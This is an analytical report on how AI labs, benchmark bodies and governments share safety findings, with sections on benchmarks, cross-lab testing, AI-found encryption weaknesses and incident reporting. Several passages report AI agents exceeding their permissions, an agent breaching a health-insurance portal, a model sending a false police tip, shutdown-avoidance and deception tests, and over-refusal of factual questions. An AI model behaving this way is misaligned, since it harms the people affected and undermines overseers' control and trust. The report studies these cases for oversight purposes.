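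| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but it was well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness. The standard score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what a model can do with minimal help, while the 100% score is more useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's own software.

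The adapter can affect a model's score more than the reasoning setting does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7%, at a higher cost, with the standard harness and the maximum reasoning setting.

Many reports soon mixed up the two kinds of score, comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW admitted making this mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize has promised to label the two conditions clearly, but its summary of results puts scores from both in a single column.

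### What gives ARC Prize the last word

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize in April 2024. No law or industry agreement put it in charge, and its authority comes mainly from controlling the hidden puzzles. Anyone can test a model on the public puzzles and announce a score, but only the foundation can run it on the semi-private set and call the result verified. Companies may display the foundation's badge next to a verified score. If the foundation believes someone has targeted the hidden puzzles or manipulated a result, it can remove the score, say so publicly and ban the offender from future tests.

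These penalties work because companies want the score. They would be much weaker if the leading labs moved to another benchmark, so ARC Prize has a reason to listen when a lab complains. It adopted the provider adapter little more than a month after OpenAI's post. The change was reasonable, and it also gave OpenAI a much better score to advertise.

Five AI labs helped pay for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation that runs the benchmark says donors get no influence over its methods or results and no special access to its hidden puzzles. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. A panel of three outside academics reviews the testing policy, but not individual results.

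The foundation has not followed all of its own rules. Its policy limits each evaluation run to $10,000, yet the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs it published cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. Raising the limit for an important model may be sensible, but the same policy limits independent developers to $10,000 when they submit a system for verification, and it normally admits commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue. Only the foundation can correct this inconsistency, though outsiders can point it out.

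### Labs share fewer safety tests

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows how differently a lab can support its claims about ability and safety. For mathematics and reasoning, OpenAI cites tests that other organisations run and that rivals also take. To support the claim that Astra is its "most aligned model", it describes a test it built itself. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so in none.

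That is important to test, and OpenAI designed the test in response to a real incident. A lab that waited for its competitors to agree on a design might release several models in the meantime. But the result compares Astra only with OpenAI's own earlier model, so a customer can't tell whether Claude or Gemini would have done better.

In their reports, Anthropic uses Petri, which Meridian Labs now runs, and Reflection relies partly on Gray Swan's tests. These outside tests cover models from many companies and are a start towards common measures, especially for prompt injection. For behaviour such as deception or exceeding permission, labs still choose much of what they measure and how they describe it.

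The competitive pressure described earlier is weaker for safety benchmarks. Customers can easily see the benefit of a model that writes better code, but they may not notice a missing safety score. A poor safety result can also attract regulators and lawsuits, so a lab has more reason to withhold it.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Even a widely shared safety test may not measure progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. Many of the safety scores closely followed both general ability and the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its "safety" score go up, and present the result as a safety achievement, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

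This can happen with a test of truthfulness. A model that knows more facts will give fewer false answers, even if its developers have done nothing to make it more honest. Users still benefit from the correct answers, but the score is weak evidence that the developers' safety research worked, and funders who rely on it may pay for improvements that would have come anyway. The paper recommended concentrating on safety goals that researchers can separate from general ability.

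Later results show that some safety measures do vary separately from capability. In Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection competition, a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack. OpenAI's improvement from 48% to 0% is harder to interpret because Astra is also much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model might stay within its limits because of better training, or because it can finish more of the tasks without breaking a rule.

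### AILuminate: a common standard by consortium

MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, had already built a widely used set of speed tests for AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots. Its president, Peter Mattson, said that companies were adding AI to their products but "have no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

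An MLCommons working group developed the test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes an open process with participants from several fields. The test covers twelve kinds of hazard, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). MLCommons judges the answers with several AI models that it has tuned for the purpose, and each system receives an overall grade and one for each hazard. The grades are relative to a reference system, so "Very Good" means somewhat better than the reference. MLCommons has published English and French results and is working on Chinese and Hindi.

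Several leading models received safety ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but did worse when testers tried to jailbreak them. MLCommons tested 39 models with a draft of the benchmark's jailbreak version and found that none kept its original safety score under attack. It calls this drop the "resilience gap". A small gap doesn't show that a model is safe, since a model that helps with every harmful request from the start can't score any lower under attack.

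AILuminate's uptake is hard to judge. MLCommons can test any publicly available model, so a company's appearance in the results doesn't mean it has adopted the benchmark. Auditors may provide a stronger incentive to use it. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the jailbreak version produces records of settings, data and results that a company can use to show that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company that wants certification could therefore have a reason to run the test even if its customers never ask about it.

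MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results from the draft without naming the systems. This gives vendors time to question an unfinished method before it damages their reputations. But customers can't use anonymous results to choose a safer product, and a vendor with a bad score faces no public pressure to improve.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, launched a public ranking of the safeguards on four leading models without waiting for the labs to agree on a standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI tested the safeguards under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A dollar figure is easier to understand than a grade, though it depends on the skill of FAR.AI's own attackers. Unlike the ranking, FAR.AI's pre-release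 testing depends on the labs' cooperation.

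## Rival labs and dangerous findings: sharing what cannot be published

Some findings are dangerous in themselves, unlike a model's leaderboard score, which gives attackers little help. Suppose a lab tests an unreleased model and discovers that the model can design a change that would make a known virus spread more easily. Publishing the design would give instructions to anyone with a suitable laboratory. But if the lab stays silent, its rivals may release models with the same ability because they did not know to test for it, and health agencies lose time to prepare.

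An embargo works fairly well for most software bugs because a patch removes the danger. But no patch can protect people from a new virus, and replacing a weak encryption method across the internet takes years. The lab can still share part of what it knows. A rival needs to know what to test for, and a vaccine developer may need to know which kind of virus to prepare for, but neither needs the design. Sharing is awkward because the organisations with most use for the warning include the lab's closest competitors.

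### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that works on significant risks to public safety and national security. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share sensitive information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes what the agreement covers. Members may exchange details of flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, and of threats, such as groups trying to steal or tamper with a model. They may also share information about "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

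The virus design would be a capability of concern, which is probably the hardest kind of finding for a company to share. A jailbreak report mainly helps rivals defend themselves, but a report about a new capability also reveals how far an unreleased model has advanced, and perhaps that a line of research they had neglected is worth pursuing.

Competition law is another obstacle, because it forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or agreeing to hold back products. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to cause trouble. But if four labs discussed a dangerous capability and then all delayed their next models, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum (2026)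 was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, so some companies' lawyers are probably still uneasy about the existing ones.

According to the February update, members have used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used it to develop guidance and test data for *dual-use* prompts, meaning questions about biology or cybersecurity that could serve good or harmful purposes. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, testified in June that the private channel was still running.

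The Forum says this sharing has helped members make their models safer, but it has given no figures. Outsiders do not know how many reports members send, how quickly they send them, or whether one member contributes most of the material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. They also want labs to routinely share data for training safeguards, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. Attackers would learn almost nothing from an annual count of reports, so the need to keep the contents secret is a weak reason to withhold the count.

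The agreement also leaves out frontier developers that are not members, so a warning about a jailbreak that works on every company's models will reach only some of the companies that need to fix it. In February the Forum planned a trial of sharing information with some non-members.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they hoped to find problems each developer's tests had missed, and that both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

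Each company chose its own tests and relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in long simulated situations for flattery, attempts to avoid shutdown, and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI tested how the Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual questions, and opportunities to deceive.

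The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of factual questions, which kept their number of false answers low, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

A company that reports a rival's model as safer than its own is more believable than one that reports the reverse. The comparisons are still rough, because each company developed its tests mainly on its own models. The models were already on sale, so users had been exposed to any problems the testers found for weeks or months. For a rival's tests to find a dangerous capability before release, a lab would have to show that rival its next product.

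Companies usually forbid competitors to use their public models to build rival products, so each round of cross-testing needs an exception that either side can withdraw. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

The exercise did not commit either company to a second round. Its closest successor is Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic later gave to Meridian Labs. Anthropic had adapted an early form of the tool to compare its models with OpenAI's. Anyone can now use it to compare any models they have access to, without needing two chief executives to agree, but it does not help with unreleased models.

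### Weaknesses in encryption: what the labs have confirmed

The most serious known finding that labs could not publish came from unreleased models. It concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and software updates secure.

Anthropic had already published some discoveries in this field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that Anthropic researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other worked on a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without putting anyone at risk.

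Later discoveries did affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA (the National Security Agency, the main US code-breaking agency), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had told them about such discoveries. The three agencies did not name the affected systems and said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist attack by a future quantum computer. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

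Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were among the finders. Their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The official US post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. Both companies told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

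An encryption method can have a weakness and still be impractical to break. Suppose an attacker has to try 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys to read a message, and a new method cuts this to 2<sup>100</sup>. The search is now about 268 million times shorter, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would still need some 40,000 years to finish it. The real figures are secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

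As with Kaminsky's DNS flaw, the labs could publish the remedy without the finding, because administrators can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But this repair will take much longer than the DNS group's three months. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the problem is, had planned to take several years to move their own systems and now expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Companies that have only a vague warning will probably take longer. A spy agency can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a better attack, and later upgrades won't protect those messages.

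### What unnamed sources say about a pause

The rest of the account comes largely from anonymous sources. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The Trump administration then asked the labs to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether they all did.

In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people said all three had paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic nevertheless published other findings on 30 November about *lattices*, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. It may have finished that work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only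 attacks on systems in use.

The same sources said the NSA had proposed rules to the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, customers would find it harder to use commercial models to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would get the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions.

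The two labs' joint statement mentioned neither a request nor a pause. It cited an argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That would be a strange way for a company to defend a pause it had chosen freely, but it makes sense if the pause was the government's idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different position on a podcast the next day, calling encryption a special case and saying the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

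If the accounts are accurate, the labs stopped a whole line of research at an agency's request, without any published order. They had reason to take the request seriously after the June export controls on two of Anthropic's models. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An agency that can delay a company's next product has considerable influence over how the company responds to informal requests.

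### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

The argument that the labs cited comes from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favours delaying the announcement of a discovery when defenders need time to assess and fix the problem, but opposes slowing the search for such discoveries. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If honest researchers stop trying, that trust loses its basis, while attackers carry on.

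Goldwasser discusses Anthropic's lattice findings as an example of healthy scrutiny. The new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems, and it does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers against mainstream lattice methods. The article discloses Goldwasser's commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and other critics of the pause make the same argument.

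One of them, the security expert Christopher Soghoian, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources put Anthropic's lost time at nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That general lag may not apply to code-breaking, which also depends on expertise and computing power. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a pause by three American companies cannot last until the rest of the world has changed its encryption.

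The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to advance its own. Each new weakness a lab finds is another secret it must guard until the replacements are in place. Goldwasser's separation of research from disclosure works only if labs can keep their results safe in between, and for software bugs that period is a few months rather than years. A narrower compromise, which Reuters' sources did not describe, would let labs keep looking for weaknesses in the new standards, which the world is about to rely on, and slow down work on the old methods, which everyone has already been advised to abandon.

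Silence also harms people who have no part in the decision. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement on 2 December. Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades, and that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants the warnings to come from NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards, rather than from the NSA. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret.

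That conflict of interest is real, but the NSA's conduct in this case doesn't fit the worst suspicions. According to VandeHei, it issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. A weakness with no replacement would be a harder test.

### A 2024 plan for warning the right people

The labs and the government had to improvise much of this, although researchers had proposed a system two years earlier. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities to dangerous abilities in AI models. A lab or outside tester that discovered such an ability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them, to give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public found out.

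In one of the paper's examples, a lab learns before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did something similar in 2026, though Anthropic chose the partners itself. In the other, harder example, an improved open-source tool for biological design makes it noticeably easier to design pathogens. No company can withdraw a tool that people have already downloaded, so the warning is useful mainly because governments can follow the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

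O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements. A presidential order already required developers of the largest models to report some test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. After that, the proposal depended more on voluntary reporting.

Many of the experts interviewed complained that definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, which could lead to too many reports or too few. A company worried about being sued for not reporting a finding might report everything and swamp the coordinator, as security reports have swamped the maintainers of curl and Linux. Another company might report nothing because it could not tell whether the law would protect it. Cryptography is one of the easier cases, since experts can calculate how much a new method reduces the work of an attack. They have no such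 measure for how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

The paper also found that no agency had clear responsibility for newer dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. The labs knew to call the NSA about encryption because it has more code-breaking expertise than anyone else in the government, but it would be less obvious whom to call about a model that had begun to evade its controls.

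### Two incidents that took months to reach the people affected

Labs also have to decide whom to tell when one of their own systems does something it shouldn't. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

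In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Fortune reported in October that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay in Philadelphia had two parts, which need different remedies. A company can't report an action it hasn't noticed, so the first remedy is better monitoring of what its agents do on real websites. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents some incidents. Once a company knows about an incident, any further delay is a choice. It may want to finish investigating, or its lawyers may want to read the report first. Neither reason requires waiting months to tell the affected organisation, which could be checking its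 own records in the meantime.

Both companies eventually made public disclosures, and OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. A lab that publishes such cases gets bad headlines, while a competitor that has just as many incidents but reports none looks safer. Counting published incidents is therefore a poor way to compare labs, and it gives them a reason to publish fewer.

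### Confidential reporting, and what makes it work for pilots

One way to reduce that penalty is to let companies report in confidence. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies would report security incidents and near misses confidentially. SAFE would notify the organisations affected, look for recurring failures, and turn them into advice, tests and detection rules that anyone could use. If such a body had been running in June, it could have given OpenAI a routine way to warn Australia.

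The model for this kind of sharing is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because the FAA will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

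That incentive works because the FAA can otherwise suspend a pilot's licence. SAFE has no penalties to waive, so a company that reports would gain mostly goodwill and access to other companies' lessons, which it might get even if only the others report. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky, but by itself gives a company little reason to start. Pilots also find NASA easier to trust because it has no products to protect and no power to punish anyone. Under the draft, SAFE would be similarly neutral, with no single vendor or part of the industry in control.

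In August the Alliance published a request for comments, not a working service. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it. The announcement does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among them, and SAFE would need the companies with the most capable agents to take part.

### Deadlines in California and New York

Two US states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The New York law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

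Either deadline is far shorter than the months that passed in the Medicare case. But California's law would probably not have covered that breach or the false tip. The law defines critical incidents mainly in terms of death, injury, catastrophic risk, and models that dangerously deceive their own developers. It also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, may fall below that threshold. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so even a report filed on time would not by itself have warned the Australian government or the Philadelphia police.

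A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident also does not speed up detection. It could make a developer less eager to look for incidents, although a company that ignored its agents' behaviour would take a large risk with its customers. The laws are more useful for rare, severe events, where a company has the strongest reasons to delay and officials have the most to gain from early notice. California's emergency office will publish annual summaries of the reports it receives, with company names left out. The Frontier Model Forum could publish similar summaries for its private channel without waiting for a law.

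### Why 1,100 employees asked for government help

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate halt. Those means would have to include a way for each company and country to check what the others are doing. Labs can share jailbreaks without such checks because a company gains little by breaking its word. But a lab that secretly kept working while its rivals slowed down could gain a decisive lead, so each has reason to doubt the others' promises. Competition law adds to the difficulty.

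Some of the signatories' employers already test one another's models and warn one another about attacks. The letter suggests that people inside the industry expect such cooperation to stop when it would require a company to give up its place in the race, not that they think voluntary action is useless. Employees may also overestimate how well governments could verify a slowdown, because few employees have negotiated or enforced an international agreement.

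The reported pause in cryptography research is a small test of their view. Three rivals apparently stopped valuable research at about the same time, though none had announced doing so alone. Because one agency asked all three to stop, none had to fear falling behind the other two. The request gave them no such assurance about companies in other countries, so the letter asked for an international effort.

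## What the cases have in common, and what changes when one leak is enough

Most of the work in the seven cases depends less on everyone cooperating than a slowdown does, since one company can undo a slowdown by carrying on. If one research group refuses to use Inspect, the other groups' tests still run, and if a maintainer ignores a good bug report, somebody else may well send another.

| Case | Who pays | Is a breach visible? | Penalty | Does a fix exist? | Who holds power in practice |
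|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability disclosure | Vendors for repairs, finders' employers for the search | A missed deadline is, but a leaker's identity may not be | Publication of the unfixed flaw | Usually | Large finders such as Project Zero |
| AI-found bugs in 2026 | Maintainers, mostly in time | Yes, once somebody has read the report | Maintainers ignore the sender | Usually, but too few people can write and check it | Maintainers, and companies that run the largest scans |
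| Jailbreak reporting | Finders, often unpaid | Only the finder sees that a lab ignored a report | Very little for the lab | Partly | The lab that runs the model |
| Red-teaming competitions | Sponsors, mainly AI labs | Mostly, because the organiser records every attempt | Exclusion from later contests | Partly | Organisers and sponsors |
| Evaluation software | The UK government, charities and volunteers | Often, because the code is public | Users switch tools or start a fork | Yes | Whoever funds and maintains the main version |
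| Shared benchmarks | Test-makers and their donors, including labs | Selective reporting is hard to see | Removal of a score, or a ban | Yes, a new test, but old scores no longer compare | Whoever holds the hidden questions |
| Dangerous findings | The lab that makes the finding | A leak is, but a withheld warning isn't | Little for staying silent | Sometimes none, or one that takes years | The labs and US security agencies |

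Most of these penalties take away something the offender will later want from the same group, such as a maintainer's attention, a verified score or a place in the next contest. They work on people who plan to come back, but would not stop someone who needs to publish only once.

The harm a breach does depends on whether it can be fixed. A careless bug report wastes an afternoon, but nobody can recall a virus design once it has been published.

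### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good can depend on the largest single contribution (the "best shot") or the smallest (the "weakest link"), and not only on the sum of all contributions, as economists had assumed. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with the defence of a city. The strength of the city's wall may depend on the builders' combined labour. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who does the least. If there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

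Suppose three builders work for 8, 8 and 3 days. Total effort is 19, the best shot is 8 and the weakest link is 3. If a fourth builder takes on a new section and works for 2 days, the total rises to 21, the best shot stays at 8 and the weakest link falls to 2.

Sorting AI-found bugs depends mainly on total effort, since an hour of competent triage helps no matter who does it. Maintaining evaluation software also depends mainly on total effort. Creating that software or a benchmark is closer to a best shot, because one good harness or benchmark can serve everybody. Red-teaming competitions are also close to a best shot. In the Arena contest, one person wrote the 63 texts that beat nine models.

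Software disclosure and jailbreak reporting are only partly weakest-link problems. One finder is enough to discover a flaw, but everyone who knows about it has to keep the embargo, and an attacker with a jailbreak that works on several models can use the model of whichever lab is slowest to respond. Keeping a dangerous finding secret is almost entirely a weakest-link problem, and so is keeping a benchmark's questions hidden, although the benchmark's owner can write new ones after a leak.

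Hirshleifer showed that groups tend to come closer to the ideal amount of a public good under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added up, and to fall further short under the best-shot rule. Under the best-shot rule, people can wait for someone else to supply the good. A builder who neglects one section of a weakest-link wall cannot rely on the neighbours' extra work, because it does not close the gap. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

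That is mildly encouraging for secrets, but in Varian's model the participant with the least to gain per unit of cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is. Each participant *i* chooses an effort *x<sub>i</sub>* to maximise *P(F)v<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the participant's gain if the system holds, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the cost per unit of effort, and *P(F)* is the chance that the system holds. *F* is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of the efforts. Under total effort, where *F* is the sum, the participant with the most to gain per unit of cost determines reliability, and everyone else free rides. Under the weakest-link rule, *F* is the minimum, so nobody benefits from doing more than the least motivated participant does.

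As a varied group grows, it will probably gain both someone keener and someone more reluctant than any current member, so it gets better at jobs that depend on total effort and worse at jobs that depend on the weakest link. The two economists' results are compatible because Hirshleifer compared what a group achieves with what would be best for it, while Varian asked how the achievement changes as the group grows. Both assume that everyone in the group wants the wall to hold, which may not be true of a lab that could overtake its rivals by ignoring an agreement.

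### Twenty testers and twenty secrets

Suppose 20 testers examine a program, and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. If their results are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 64%.

Suppose 20 people hold a secret, and each has a 2% chance of publishing it. By the same reasoning, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. With 100 people in each group, the chance of finding the flaw rises to more than 99%, but the chance of a leak rises to 87%. To limit the risk of a leak to 5% with 20 holders, each holder's chance of publishing would have to be at most about 1 in 390.

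Extra testers also burden maintainers with duplicate reports. If 500 people look for the same bug and each has a 5% chance of finding it, the expected number of reports is 500 × 0.05 = 25. The maintainer needs one of them, and the other 24 are duplicates like those that filled the Linux kernel's private list.

Testers are *independent* if knowing one tester's result doesn't help you predict another's. Testers who share tools are not independent. In the extreme case, all 20 run the same AI model and always get the same answer. Either all of them find the flaw or none does, so the chance of finding it drops from 64% to 5%. The expected number of reports stays the same, because expected values add whether or not the results are independent. Across a program with many bugs, maintainers would get as many reports as before, but about fewer different bugs.

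Real tools fall somewhere in between. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs found in nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with those found by another model. The other model found 5% of the bugs that Luna always missed and 87% of those that Luna found every time. If it had found the same number of bugs at random within each category, its success rate would have been between 12% and 17%. Some of this overlap must occur because certain bugs are easier to find, which would be true for human testers too. But across 28 types of bug, Luna's runs matched one another better than they matched a reference set of bugs found by people, with a median ratio of 6.3. People working without these tools may therefore still find bugs that the tools miss.

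Using several models can find slightly more vulnerabilities than rerunning the best one, and can cost less. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover 95 known vulnerabilities. Four passes by the best single model found 65, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. Twelve passes by three cheap models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of the best model's four passes. Because AI originally discovered all 95, the test cannot measure what AI tools collectively miss.

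Models can also share mistakes, which matters when one AI judges another, as in the Arena. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. An evaluator who checks one company's model with another company's therefore gets a less independent opinion than they might expect.

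Leaks aren't independent either. If all 20 holders keep the secret on one server, a single theft exposes it however careful they are. And a holder who expects somebody else to publish soon may rush to publish first and get the credit.

### The unilateralist's curse

The 2% chance of a leak could represent carelessness or greed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that secrets are at risk even when every holder is careful and wants what is best for everyone. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing, and that person's estimate of its value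 is the most likely to be too high.

In their model, publishing has a true value *V*, which is negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with some random error. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly judges the value to be positive, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, the formula used above for leaks. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring publication. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

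The same problem occurs in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Similarly, any leading lab could block a slowdown that required all of them to agree. But a lab might refuse because it wanted to win, a motive their model leaves out, and better information would not change its decision.

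"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. One way to follow this principle is to pool information and discuss it. But when a finding is dangerous, people may disagree about whether to share the details at all.

Another approach is for each person to allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic. In a version of the model where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. This requires no communication, so it suits a lab that doesn't know which rivals have made the same discovery, although the lab still has to guess how many there are.

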